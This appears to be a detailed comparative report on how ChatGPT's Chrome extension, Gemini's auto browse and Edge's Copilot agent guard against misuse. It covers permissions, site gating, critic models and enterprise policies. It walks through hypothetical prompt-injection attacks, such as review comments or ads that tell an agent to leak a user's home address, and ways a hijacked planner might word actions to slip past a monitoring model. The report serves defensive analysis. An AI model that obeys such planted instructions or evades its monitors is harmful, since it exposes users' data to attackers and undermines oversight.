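At installation, Chrome asks the user to accept far more than the agent uses by default. OpenAI narrows some of these permissions in its own software:

| What Chrome permits | OpenAI's own limit |
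|---|---|
| Read and change data on all websites | A prompt for each new host, plus the blocklist |
| Access the page debugger | Full developer access is off until the user enables it |
| Read and change history on all signed-in devices | A prompt for each request (June 2026) |
| Manage downloads | Site rules, where an administrator sets them (November 2026) |
| Read and change bookmarks | No separate prompt documented |
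| Communicate with cooperating applications on the computer | No separate prompt documented |

Chrome grants the debugger permission once, at installation, but OpenAI adds a separate "Developer mode", which gives the agent controlled access to network traffic, console output and runtime errors through the interface that Chrome's developer tools use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* and *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* both say that this mode is off by default for each user. The default is sensible, since few people who want help with a form need the agent to inspect network traffic, but only OpenAI's own code enforces it.

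Chrome blocks the extension from uploading files from the computer until the user opens the extension's details page and turns on "Allow access to file URLs". This takes several steps outside ChatGPT, so a user is unlikely to do it by clicking through a prompt in a hurry. Once turned on, though, the setting applies to every later task.

Atlas's agent could not download files or reach other applications, and users could not override these limits. ChatGPT's built-in browser supports downloads, and the desktop app has a separate plugin, Computer Use, that operates other applications. OpenAI has replaced some of Atlas's fixed prohibitions with settings and prompts, which makes the agent more useful but makes its safety depend more on what users choose.

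When the agent works in Chrome, OpenAI stores whatever becomes part of the conversation, including page text, screenshots and the agent's commands. It says it does not store a separate, complete record of what the agent does. That is better for privacy than a full recording, but an organisation investigating a mistake may have to reconstruct what happened from the conversation.

### Site tools

OpenAI's agent can use some websites without clicking or typing. Normally it adds an item to a shopping cart by finding the right button on the page. If the shop offers a site tool, which is a function for a task such as adding items, the agent calls that function instead. Websites provide site tools through WebMCP, a proposed web standard.

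As of late August 2026, site tools work only in the built-in browser. They need no setup on accounts that have access to them. ChatGPT discovers the tools on a page and can use any that match the request, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. An arrow in the address bar turns blue while ChatGPT is using them, and users can turn site tools off in the browser's permission settings.

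A site tool acts in the user's logged-in session and may do things the page has no button for. The site's owner decides which tools to offer, so a dishonest owner has a new way to request data. A hotel's tool for checking availability needs the dates of a stay, but it might also request a home address and a passport number.

ChatGPT applies several checks to site tools. It first asks the user for permission to use the website. Before each call, it reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. If the tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request. It also asks for confirmation before sharing personal information, making a purchase, deleting data, changing account permissions or sending a message. OpenAI says site tools follow the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks.

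ChatGPT has a stricter rule for sensitive information. Immediately before sending it, ChatGPT explains what it will share, where the information will go and why, then waits for confirmation, even if the user has already approved the website or the whole task. In the hotel example, the dates should go through, and the passport number should produce a prompt that names the hotel as the recipient. Users can judge that specific request much more easily than whether to trust the hotel's website in general.

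The weak point is deciding what counts as sensitive. An unreleased price in a spreadsheet is harder to recognise as sensitive than a passport number because it looks like any other number. OpenAI also says that instructions from a site or tool "cannot authorize" ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. Like Anthropic's ban on following instructions found in web pages, this rule probably depends on a model's judgement.

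Two other limits look more like ones that code can enforce. Each tool is available only on the page that provides it and only while that page is open. Tools that come solely from embedded content do not work, so an advertisement's frame cannot add its own tools to a reputable page.

### What has changed since June

The June documentation remains the most detailed public account of the extension's prompts, but OpenAI has since changed parts of the product. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, current in November 2026, shows several differences:

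| Feature | June 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension's name | Codex Chrome extension | ChatGPT Chrome extension |
| Temporary approval | Lasts for the current chat | Can last for one response or the whole conversation |
| Approval for all sites | One switch for website access | Savable approvals for access, uploads, downloads, developer access and history |
| Browsing history | No "always allow" option | Members can save an approval if the administrator permits it |
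| Automatic review | Not mentioned | Available for eligible browser actions |

The basic design seems unchanged, with approvals for individual websites and an option to save them. The change most likely to surprise users is in how approvals for access to browsing history work. The June documentation describes a prompt every time, but users may now be able to save an approval and forget about it. OpenAI describes this option for administrators, so it may work differently on personal accounts.

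The advice on when to use each browser is also out of date. In June, OpenAI recommended the built-in browser for pages that did not require a login and Chrome for those that did. Since July, the built-in browser has handled both, and it is now the more cautious choice for a task that involves only one or two accounts.

### What a workspace starts with

OpenAI gives administrators more control over approvals than Anthropic documents for Claude in Chrome. Administrators can turn off automatic review for all browser use or for particular sites, stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals, and set how long an ordinary approval lasts. They can also disable the built-in browser or the extension.

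An administrator can set a "requirement", which employees cannot relax, or a "default", which they can change within the limits of any requirements. A setting left at "Not configured" takes its value from another policy or from the product. OpenAI's page for administrators does not give the product's values for site access, automatic review or saved approvals. The best guess is that a workspace that has configured nothing follows the behaviour OpenAI documents for individuals, with a prompt for each new host and no restriction on which hosts an employee may approve.

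It is also unclear whether employees can install the Browser and Chrome plugins before an administrator acts. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that new plugins and apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, though new workspaces start with a selected set of apps enabled. The Browser and Chrome plugins may be exceptions to this rule. Administrators can check in the console, where they can make a plugin available, install it for everyone or disable it.

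Enterprise access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model was off by default at launch in September 2026, but that default covers the model and not the browser. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* also reports an internal test of computer use in difficult business scenarios, in which the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Confirmations and automated review improved the results further. The scenarios included deleting data and sharing a dashboard too broadly, which an agent can do by mistake without an attacker. OpenAI gives only relative figures for this test, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's injection rates.

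ChatGPT processes administrators' policies from top to bottom. If a matching policy has the setting "Stops after match", ChatGPT skips everything below it, including the workspace baseline. For example, a company might block all but ten sites in its baseline, then give the marketing team a separate policy that permits uploads and stops after a match. The marketing team would then lose the site restrictions unless its policy repeated them. Administrators can catch this mistake by using OpenAI's preview to check the policy that applies to one person from each group.

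## Gemini in Chrome: permitted sites chosen for each task

By default, OpenAI's agent prompts the user about each new website, while Google's prompts only about certain sensitive sites. For other sites, software in Chrome estimates which ones a task needs and tries to limit the agent to those.

Google uses the name Gemini in Chrome for two features with different defaults. One is a side-panel assistant that answers questions about open pages and drafts text. The other, auto browse, is an agent that opens sites, clicks and types. Parker described the agent's security design on 8 December 2025, about seven weeks before Google released auto browse.

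### How Chrome chooses the sites

The agent's main model, the planner, reads pages and proposes the next step. Google trains it on known attacks and steers it to prefer the user's instructions to anything on a page. Since neither measure rules out injection, the design also limits what the planner can reach. Google calls the main limit Agent Origin Sets. It works in four steps:

1. The planner proposes an origin that it wants to read or use.
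2. A gating function, which never receives content from web pages, judges whether the origin is relevant to the user's task.
3. If it is relevant, Chrome adds the origin to one of two sets. The model may read content from a read-only origin. On a read-writable origin, the agent may also click and type.
4. If it is not relevant, Chrome does not let the agent go there. It also withholds that origin's content from the model when the content appears in a frame on another page.

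The same check applies when a page itself tries to send the agent to a new origin. Results from tools outside the web have no origin, so Chrome classifies each call to those tools as a read or a write and checks whether it suits the task.

The sets last for one session, so site permissions don't build up over months, as they can when someone keeps clicking "always allow" in Claude or ChatGPT. The drawback is that the user has less say in which sites are used. Auto browse shows a plan and waits for the user to click "Start Task" before it begins, but the July 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* notes that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them.

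### A shopping task

Parker illustrates the design with a user who asks the agent to find a well-reviewed plain T-shirt and put two in the cart at a particular shop. The planner proposes a clothing review site, which can be read-only, and the shop, which must be read-writable.

The review page carries an advertisement in a frame from an advertising company's origin. That origin is in neither set, so Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model, though the user still sees the advertisement. Any instructions hidden in the advertisement never reach the planner. This protection is valuable because an attacker can buy space on many reputable sites without breaking into any of them.

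Readers' comments on the review page are different. They belong to the review site's own origin, so the model does read them. Suppose one comment persuades the planner to send the shopper's home address to a stranger. The planner has a few ways to try:

- **Opening the stranger's site.** The gating function should reject it, because the site has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt.
- **Posting the home address as a comment on the review site.** Chrome should refuse, because the site is read-only.
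- **Hiding the home address in a link.** A web server receives the full address of any page a browser requests, so text at the end of a link reaches the server as soon as the page loads. Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. A link that contains somebody's home address should fail this check.

Ordinary code enforces the check on links, but Parker does not explain how Chrome decides whether an address is known. A strict version would presumably block many legitimate addresses, such as search results pages, so the agent would have to use the site's search box instead.

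At the shop, the planner proposes clicking "Add to cart". A second model compares this step with the user's request and approves it. When the agent reaches the payment page, it stops and prompts the user to complete the purchase.

Origin sets offer much less protection against an attack that stays within one site. A product review at the shop could contain instructions to paste the user's home address into a public question to the seller. The sets permit this because the agent is allowed to read and type at the shop. The problem is worse in webmail, because strangers' messages and the "Send" button share an origin. In these cases the user has to rely on Chrome's other defences.

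### What the first release left out

Parker says Google's first version of origin gating tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. That is a reasonable concern, since limits that are too strict could stop the agent from opening sites it needs.

It is less clear what the simpler version allows, because Parker's description fits two possibilities. The agent may be able to read only the sites on which it can also type. The review site in the example would then have to be read-writable, and the agent could post the home address there. Alternatively, Chrome may restrict where the agent acts but leave reading largely open, in which case the advertisement could still reach the model.

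Google does not seem to have announced adding the read-only set. By July 2026, it described auto browse as restricting its activity to "the websites and actions relevant to your task", which would be true with or without a separate read-only set. It is safer to assume that this set is still only planned, and to use independent tests of Chrome to judge how well it keeps sites apart in practice.

### The User Alignment Critic

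The User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, approved the click on "Add to cart". It checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. If an action doesn't, the critic vetoes it and sends the reason to the planner so that the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. A variant of the critic also checks new origins.

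The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered page content, so an attacker who controls a web page can put text in front of the planner but not the critic. Parker credits this arrangement to the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps the model that holds authority away from untrusted text, and to CaMeL, a related design from Google DeepMind.

This isolation can hide relevant context from the critic. If a shop uses the label "Continue" for the button that places an order, the critic, working from a short description, may treat the click as a harmless step in a shopping task. A reviewer that can see the page, such as Anthropic's, might detect the total and the card number beside the button. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that it also has a simpler job.

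An attacker may also be able to influence the critic indirectly. Parker says that web content cannot poison it "directly", but the description of a typing action presumably has to include the text to be typed, which the planner writes after reading the page. A hijacked planner might therefore word that text to look like part of the task. This would be harder than placing an instruction on a page, because the attacker has to go through one model to mislead another, but the critic's isolation doesn't rule it out.

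### Scanning pages for injections

A classifier checks every page the agent reads for indirect prompt injection, in addition to Chrome's usual scanning for scams aimed at people. The classifier runs at the same time as the planner, so the planner may already have read a malicious page when the classifier flags it. Chrome then prevents the agent from acting on that content.

The classifier could catch an instruction in a product review even if the resulting action looked like ordinary shopping. If it missed the instruction, the critic could still catch an action unrelated to the task. An attack would get past both only if its wording were inconspicuous and its action resembled the task. The request to send the seller a question that includes the home address might meet both conditions.

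Google tests these defences with automated systems that generate malicious sites. Security researchers write the first attacks and language models produce variations on them. The tests prioritise social media posts and advertisements, which reach many people, and lasting harm such as payments and stolen credentials. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Parker gives no success rates for the attacks, so Google's results can't be compared with Anthropic's published figures.

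### Which confirmations rely on a model

Chrome's prompts differ in what triggers them. The table combines Parker's design with the safeguards that Google listed for auto browse in July 2026.

| Step | What Chrome asks of the user | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | Check the plan and click "Start Task" | Part of the normal procedure |
| Opening a banking or medical site | Confirm | Fixed list of sensitive sites |
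| Signing in with a saved password | Give permission | Request to Google Password Manager |
| Completing a purchase | Confirm, or take over | Model's judgement, at least in part |
| Sending a message | Confirm, or take over | Model's judgement, at least in part |
| Submitting a form, changing data or scheduling an event | Confirm | Not specified |
| Accepting terms of service or creating an account | Take over | Not specified |

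The fixed list is the most predictable of these, but it applies only to sites Google has included, and Parker does not say which ones. It probably covers large banks but could easily omit a small employer's payroll portal.

The prompts before purchases and messages are less certain to appear. Parker compares the mechanism to Google's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy Google is still working to improve. In its list for users, Google says only that Gemini "aims to ask" before some actions and "may ask" the user to take over others. Google also warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible if it does.

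Code could recognise some of the steps in the lower rows. For instance, a browser can detect when a page submits a standard web form, although many modern sites send data without one. If Chrome reliably asked before every submission, the user could stop the question to the seller, but Chrome would also ask very often, since even a search box can be a form. Google probably uses some judgement about which submissions matter.

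Since the launch, Google may have changed which steps the user confirms and which the user must perform. In January 2026, Android Authority reported that auto browse would ask for confirmation before a purchase and leave the user to send a social media post. By July, Google listed finalising a payment among the steps for the user to complete and sending communications among those to confirm. Leaving a step to the user is the stronger safeguard, because the user has to go to the page and perform it, whereas a confirmation takes one click. If the two accounts reflect a real change, Google has relaxed the safeguard for messages and tightened it for payments.

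### Signing in

With the user's permission, Gemini can sign in to a site through Google Password Manager, which fills in the saved password without giving it to the model. An injected instruction therefore cannot get the agent to repeat a password filled in this way.

The permission applies to one site and can remain after the task ends. Users can review the sites in the password manager's settings, under "Gemini can sign in for you", and delete any they no longer want. Unlike the origin sets, this list can grow over time.

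Keeping the password secret does not limit what the agent can do after login. If the user has already signed in to the site, the agent doesn't need the password manager, so the password manager prompt never appears. Chrome then relies on the relevance check and, if the site is on the fixed list, the sensitive-site prompt.

Google states that auto browse can use a broad range of sites even if the user has not connected the related apps. Someone who declined to connect Gmail may be surprised that the agent could still open it as a web page and find the same messages there.

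### Sharing up to ten tabs

The assistant can read open pages without auto browse. According to TechRepublic's *Google Touts ‘Biggest Upgrade to Chrome in Its History’ With Gemini AI*, consumers have to opt in when they first use Gemini in Chrome. It does not work in Incognito mode. A glow around the page and an icon on the tab show when the user is sharing content.

When sharing is on, Gemini receives the tab the user is viewing, and the user can select up to ten tabs to share, according to Google's *Use the Gemini in Chrome AI browsing assistant, now generally available* (2025). Thurrott's *Gemini in Chrome is Now Available to Workspace Customers* puts the limit at ten tabs in addition to the current one, while Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) give ten as the maximum. This difference hardly matters for security. Sharing of the current tab matters more because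 it stays on until the user turns it off, so a person who enabled it to summarise an article may later share something private without deciding again.

In auto browse, the planner can also use tabs that the user has shared in the same session, even if they are irrelevant to the task. For example, a manager might share a salary spreadsheet with Gemini, ask a question about it, and then use the same chat to order office chairs. The gating function still controls which new sites the agent can open, but the salaries are already in the model's context, and the agent could type them into the furniture shop's site.

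Starting a new chat for the order should avoid this, as long as the manager does not share the spreadsheet again. Google also advises users to be especially watchful when they use auto browse and connected apps in the same chat.

### Who has auto browse at home

Anyone in a supported region with a personal Google account that qualifies for the Gemini app can use the assistant. Auto browse requires a paid plan, and as of early December 2026 Google offers it to consumers in only two countries.

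| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | US subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, on computers |
| May 2026 | US subscribers to the same plans, on Android |
| October 2026 | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in India, on computers and Android |
| 3 December 2026 | AI Plus subscribers in the US and India |

The first version ran on macOS, Windows and Chromebook Plus (Tabriz, *The new era of browsing*). The news site Chrome Unboxed covered the Android release in the US. Google limited the Indian launch to devices set to English (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). The extension to AI Plus, a cheaper plan, puts the agent in front of many more people. Google sells that plan in over 160 countries and territories (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

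In July, Google allowed AI Pro subscribers up to 20 multi-step tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200. Auto browse did not work on iPhones or iPads.

Subscribers can switch the agent off with a setting called "Let Gemini browse for you". Google does not say whether the setting is on by default, but it probably is for people with an eligible plan, because the instructions for a first task don't include a step for turning it on. If so, a subscriber's first decision about the agent is whether to click "Start Task". After a task, an icon in Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini visited.

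### The assistant at work

Google Workspace is Google's paid suite of email, documents and administration tools for organisations. For its customers, the assistant is on by default. Google (2025) describes two settings that control it, and both have to permit it:

- **The Gemini app service** covers Gemini on the web, on phones and in Chrome. It starts on.
- **GeminiSettings** is a Chrome policy that covers only Gemini in Chrome. It starts at 0, which allows the feature.

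The second setting can take its value from a broader policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, which sets the default for Chrome's generative AI features. According to *Gemini in Chrome*, a Google help page for administrators, the broader policy turns the assistant off only when it is set to not allow AI features. Leaving it unset has the same effect as allowing them. Google lists "Allow feature without improving AI models" as the default for Workspace Education and for browsers that an organisation manages through Chrome Enterprise. This value leaves the assistant on but prevents Google from using the organisation's data to improve its models.

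Google extended Gemini in Chrome to users in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East on 16 June 2026 (*Gemini in Chrome expands to more languages and regions*, 2026). The assistant was again on by default unless an administrator had already disabled one of the two settings, so an organisation there could have acquired it that month without changing anything.

At the October 2025 launch, Google blocked Gemini in Chrome for customers that had signed its HIPAA agreement. It warned other customers that some of the Gemini app's compliance certifications did not yet cover the Chrome version.

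Chrome 159, which Google scheduled for release on 8 December 2026, adds a policy called GeminiChromeFileUploadSettings, according to KBY Technologies' *Chrome 159 GeminiChromeFileUploadSettings*. Administrators can use it to stop employees from uploading files to Gemini in Chrome without disabling the assistant. If they leave it unset, employees can upload files. The policy does not cover text pasted into a prompt or pages that Gemini reads from open tabs. It applies to a browser profile, so it may not affect an employee's personal profile on the same computer.

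### Auto browse at work

Google treats the agent more cautiously than the assistant. Still and Berschadski (2026) announced in *New ways to navigate the AI era* on 22 April that auto browse was available to eligible Workspace users in the US and could "now be turned on via policy". But in May, Google still told administrators on its help page that auto browse was "not currently available for managed users".

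The help page was probably out of date. Auto browse had reached some consumers with Chrome 144, and on 31 March Google was still promising a policy called GeminiActOnWebSettings for the enterprise launch. The May help page listed that policy and two others for controlling auto browse, immediately above the note that managed users could not have the feature. Google seems to have prepared the page before the launch and not fully revised it. By June, Google's enterprise help guide, *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*, presented auto browse as an ordinary feature.

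The help page seems to have changed since. According to KBY Technologies' summary of the page on 8 December, managed users do not get auto browse by default, which matches the April announcement. A Workspace customer that has changed nothing should therefore have the assistant but not the agent. On Anthropic's Team plans, by contrast, the extension is on unless an owner disables it.

### Leaving the auto browse policies unset

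The April announcement implies that auto browse stays off while GeminiActOnWebSettings is unset, but Google's help page for administrators does not state this. Another policy, GeminiSettings, follows GenAiDefaultSettings when an administrator leaves it unset, and GenAiDefaultSettings usually permits features. GeminiActOnWebSettings is unlikely to work the same way, because that would contradict the announcement. If it did, eligible employees at many US companies would have the agent without anyone having chosen it. An administrator who wants the agent off can make sure by setting GeminiActOnWebSettings explicitly or by disabling Gemini in Chrome altogether.

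The other two policies, GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs, hold an organisation's lists of allowed and blocked sites. Google does not document on the help page what happens when these are unset either. If both lists are empty, an agent that an administrator has turned on could presumably use any site that Chrome's own checks accept, including internal systems where employees are logged in.

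Filling in only the allowlist may not narrow the agent's access. In Chrome's older pairs of policies with similar names, such as those for JavaScript and pop-up windows, the lists are exceptions to a general setting. If the auto browse policies work the same way, a company that turns the agent on everywhere and then lists five approved sites has restricted nothing. It would need to leave the general setting off and allow the five sites as exceptions, assuming Chrome supports that combination for auto browse. An administrator can check by giving a test account one approved site and asking the agent to use another.

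## Microsoft Edge: a list of trusted sites and three protection levels

Microsoft Edge starts every task from the same list of trusted sites, which Microsoft compiled in advance, whereas Chrome works out a new set of permitted sites for each task. Edge users choose one of three protection levels, which determine how much the agent can do without asking and whether the list has any effect.

Microsoft calls the agent Browse with Copilot. It began as Copilot Actions in Edge, an opt-in preview released on 23 October 2025. By August 2026, Microsoft was rolling it out to US subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium, a paid consumer plan, and said other countries would follow.

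Even for subscribers, the agent does nothing until they open Copilot, select "Browse with Copilot" and type a request. On first use, a consent dialog explains how the feature works and asks the user to acknowledge its risks. Accepting it lets the agent run but doesn't settle which sites it may use. That depends on the protection level:

- **Light** lets Copilot act on most sites without asking.
- **Balanced**, which Microsoft recommends, lets Copilot act on commonly trusted sites and asks about others.
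- **Strict** asks about every site.

Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), published with the preview, named Balanced as the default, and it probably still is for new users. The document described only Balanced and Strict, so Light may have been added later.

### One errand at each level

Suppose someone needs a new vacuum cleaner filter. Copilot has to find the part number on the manufacturer's site, read a thread on a large discussion site about which cheap copies fit, and order one from a small spare-parts shop. Assume Microsoft's list includes the manufacturer and the discussion site but not the shop.

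| Step | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the manufacturer's site | No site prompt | No site prompt | Site prompt |
| Open the discussion site | No site prompt | No site prompt | Site prompt |
| Open the parts shop | Probably no site prompt | Site prompt | Site prompt |
| Place the order | Asks for the user's attention | Asks for the user's attention | Asks for the user's attention |

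At each site prompt, the user can choose "Always allow", "Allow once" or "Cancel". The last row is the same at every level because Microsoft's requests for supervision do not depend on the level. These requests cover purchases, reservations, outgoing email and deleting calendar events, among other things.

Balanced works well for this task because the user sees only one approval prompt, for the site they are least likely to know. Strict produces three prompts. Almost anyone would approve the one for the manufacturer's site without thinking, and that habit could carry over to the more important prompt for the unfamiliar site.

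"Always allow" makes Strict less tiresome, but someone who keeps choosing it will have their own allowlist after a few weeks. Strict will then work much like Balanced, with that list in place of Microsoft's. The personal list may well be better, since it contains only sites the person uses.

### What a list of trusted sites can stop

Microsoft's list is most useful against attackers who have to bring people to their own site. A fake parts shop registered last week won't be on the list, so at the Balanced level the agent has to ask before using it.

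The list also makes it harder to send a user's data to an attacker. For example, a comment in the discussion thread could tell Copilot to enter the user's home address on a stranger's website. If Copilot tries to do this, the user sees a prompt because the site is not on the list, and can notice that the site is unrelated to vacuum cleaners. In Light, the same attack might produce no site prompt.

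But the comment still reached the model. The list covers sites, and the operator of a popular site doesn't write most of what appears on it. Popularity also makes a site more attractive to someone planting hostile text. Advertisements raise a similar problem. Copilot takes screenshots of the page it is using, so an advertisement in view presumably reaches the model too.

Like Chrome's origin sets, the list does little against an attack that stays on one permitted site. The comment could contain instructions for Copilot to reply in the thread with the user's address. If the user is logged in there, Copilot can post the reply without opening a new site. Microsoft's examples of actions that need supervision don't include posting a comment, though the examples are not a complete list.

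Some well-known domains also let anyone create a page, such as a survey or a shared document. If Microsoft's list includes one, an attacker can collect data there under a trusted name. Google plans to make some sites read-only for its agent, which would prevent the forum reply. Microsoft doesn't describe a read-only setting, so its agent can apparently both read and type on any site it may use.

### Checks on particular sites and tasks

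Microsoft has other checks that don't depend on whether a site is on the list. One is a relevance check, in which a second model looks for signs that the agent has drifted from the user's task. In Microsoft's example, Edge pauses the task, warns that en.wikipedia.org might not be related to it, and lets the user continue or cancel. The check concerns the task and not the site's reputation, so it can flag even a reputable site like Wikipedia.

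In the vacuum cleaner example, this check could catch an instruction to open the user's webmail and look for an old invoice. It would be less effective against a reply in the discussion thread, since the agent has good reason to be on that site. Microsoft says only that Copilot "may" ask about an unrelated site. It's also unclear whether the second model receives text from the page. If it does, an attacker could try to influence it. Google's equivalent never receives web content.

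The agent is more cautious on email and banking sites. In the 2025 preview, it stopped and asked for permission when it detected these or other sensitive contexts, such as health sites or sensitive topics. By August 2026, Microsoft said Copilot asks the user to monitor its work or take control on higher-risk sites. Monitoring helps only if the user keeps watching, whereas a permission request at least stops the agent until the user answers.

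Edge blocks some sites outright, using Microsoft blocklists that cover high-risk categories such as adult content and gambling. SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that warns Edge users about scams and malware, also runs while Copilot is browsing, and the agent cannot click past its warning page. According to Microsoft, SmartScreen can block a newly confirmed scam for all Edge users within minutes, and Microsoft can update the agent's own blocklist within hours. Both measures need someone to identify the site first.

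Microsoft also scans page content for malicious instructions with a service called Prompt Shields. In October 2025 it was testing two more defences. Spotlighting marks web content so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and Task Tracker checks changes in the model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed the model's goal. Microsoft promised to report on how well they work, but its announcement gave no success rates for attacks.

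Users can add sites to an allowlist and a blocklist in Edge's settings. As in ChatGPT, the allowlist only removes the prompt for the sites on it, so the agent can still ask to visit others. Copilot is never allowed to visit a site on the blocklist. At any protection level, blocking a bank's site is a more reliable way to keep the agent out of an account than relying on the banking prompt.

### Passwords stay out of reach, but sessions do not

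Copilot cannot use the passwords, autofill data or payment cards saved in Edge. To pay for the vacuum filter, the user has to take over the tab and enter the card number, unless the shop already has a card on file.

Copilot can, however, use the browser's cookies, so if the user is already signed in to a site that Copilot may use, Copilot is signed in too. For most people this weakens the password restriction considerably, because they stay signed in to their email and favourite shops for months. The restriction still prevents Copilot from copying a saved password into a hostile page or using accounts that the user has signed out of. Chrome, by contrast, lets Gemini sign in with a saved password if the user gives permission.

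Microsoft suggests that users avoid sharing sessions by either deleting all cookies before using the agent or starting with a new browser profile. The new profile is much less trouble because it doesn't affect the user's everyday logins. Microsoft also advises people not to use the agent for banking, medical records or highly confidential data, and to begin with familiar sites.

Copilot's tab scope is the current browser window, so it can use any tab open there, for example to summarise several pages and then act on the summary. Someone with a payslip open beside the parts shop is therefore relying on Copilot not to use the payslip. Moving it to another window should take it out of scope.

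Screenshots cover only the tabs Copilot is working in. Microsoft saves them with the conversation for up to 30 days, or until the user deletes the conversation, and says it doesn't use them for training.

### Are downloads still disabled?

In October 2025, Microsoft published an unusually specific list of things the agent could not do. Its August 2026 consumer documentation covers only some of them.

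| Capability | October 2025 preview | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use saved passwords and form data | Disabled | Still disabled; Microsoft also names the wallet |
| Download files | Disabled | Not mentioned |
| Open the file or folder picker | Disabled | Not mentioned |
| Open Edge's settings pages | Disabled | Not mentioned |
| Launch other applications | Blocked | Not mentioned |
| Grant a site camera or microphone access | Blocked | Existing permissions are suspended while Copilot interacts with the site |

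Microsoft may have written a shorter page for a wider audience. It does not seem to have announced that Copilot can now download files, and it would have little reason to drop most of the restrictions, which are sensible. Still, it's risky to rely on them without checking. Asking Copilot to download a harmless PDF would show whether a particular version of Edge still blocks downloads.

These are also the strongest limits in the product if Edge's own code enforces them, as Microsoft's description implies. If Microsoft relaxed the ban on downloads, an attack that now ends with a misleading web page could put a malicious file on the user's computer.

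The last row has an exception. When Copilot only opens a site, the site keeps the permissions the user has given it, including camera access. Edge suspends those permissions once Copilot starts clicking, searching or scrolling.

### Agent Mode in Edge for Business

Edge for Business is the version of the browser people get when they sign in with a work account. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents* (2025) announced its agent, Agent Mode, on 18 November 2025. Before anyone could use it, an administrator had to turn on Copilot Mode (a bundle of AI features), then turn on Agent Mode separately and supply a list of approved sites.

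Microsoft has since simplified this. According to *New in Edge for Business* (May 2026), it replaced the single Copilot Mode switch with a control for each feature and gave the agent its own policy. Microsoft now also uses the name Browse with Copilot for the work version. The feature requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and in May Microsoft excluded customers in the European Economic Area. In early December 2026, Microsoft still described it as a limited preview for organisations that had opted in.

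Employees can't use the agent until an administrator acts, even if they turn it on themselves. If the policy AllowBrowsingWithCopilot is unset, Microsoft's policy reference for Edge 148 and later describes the feature as "off by default, and users can turn it on". But the agent works only on sites listed in a second policy, BrowsingWithCopilotAllowList, and an empty list disables it.

This could surprise an administrator who fills in the site list for everyone but leaves the main policy unset, expecting the agent to stay off. Microsoft's administrator guide, *Configure browsing with Copilot*, says the main policy must be enabled before the option appears, which conflicts with the policy reference. Setting the policy to "disabled" for everyone outside a pilot group keeps the agent off for them whichever document is correct.

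### How the work list differs from the consumer list

At work, the agent can visit only the sites on the allowlist. Employees can see the list in Edge's settings but cannot approve another site when a task needs one. If the vacuum cleaner belonged to an office and the administrator had approved only the manufacturer's site, Copilot could find the part number but could not visit the parts shop.

Administrators can enter sites one by one or tick a box that allows a list of common work sites compiled by Microsoft. The box saves time, but Microsoft's list has the same weakness as the consumer list, because work tools contain a lot of text from outsiders, such as support tickets and comments on shared files. In 2025, Microsoft originally advised starting with a short list of approved sites, which is also easier to check for places where strangers can write.

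A company can use a blocklist to make exceptions to its allowed sites. Blocked sites take precedence over allowed ones, so it could allow example.com and block payroll.example.com. The result is less clear if it blocks example.com but allows help.example.com. The first rule would block help.example.com, but Microsoft also gives more specific subdomains precedence over less specific ones, which would allow it. An administrator who needs that combination should test it, and the new settings can take up to 90 minutes to reach employees' computers.

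The policy also does not apply to a browser profile signed in with a personal Microsoft account. An employee with a Microsoft 365 Premium subscription might therefore be able to open a personal profile on a work computer and use the consumer agent, which has looser lists. The agent could then reach any work site the employee had signed in to from that profile. To prevent this, a company would have to restrict personal profiles separately.

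### Which data protection rules apply

Many organisations use Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting company data. Its data loss prevention (DLP) rules can stop people from copying text out of a confidential page or uploading a sensitive file. Microsoft says these rules also apply to the agent, as do restrictions on who may use a document and how.

Microsoft says Copilot in Edge cannot access the content of a page that an organisation has protected with DLP, and the employee sees a message explaining why. This is more useful than a ban on copying and pasting alone, because an agent can read a figure on one page and type it into another without using the clipboard. If the model never receives the figure, an injected instruction cannot make it repeat the figure elsewhere.

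These protections cover only data that the organisation has already labelled or described in a rule. If a company has never set up DLP, the agent has no DLP rules to follow, and it can read an unlabelled spreadsheet of salaries if the site that hosts it is on the allowlist.

Microsoft also advertises Enterprise Data Protection, which keeps prompts and responses within the customer's own Microsoft 365 environment and out of model training. This promise covers how Microsoft handles the data, but it does not stop an agent from typing the same data into a third-party website.

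The business agent asks for the user's input when a site requires authentication and before final steps such as saving or submitting. These prompts cover more situations than the consumer examples, and they might stop the unwanted forum reply that the consumer version could allow.

### Copilot Cowork, with a wider reach

Businesses are now more likely to encounter a different Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across documents, email and websites. It is separate from Anthropic's Claude Cowork, though it can run on Claude models, among others. On 19 November, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026) that Cowork in Edge's side pane had become generally available to organisations with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and usage-based billing. Microsoft's product page for Edge for Business, *The enterprise browser for secure AI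 at work*, now promotes Cowork too.

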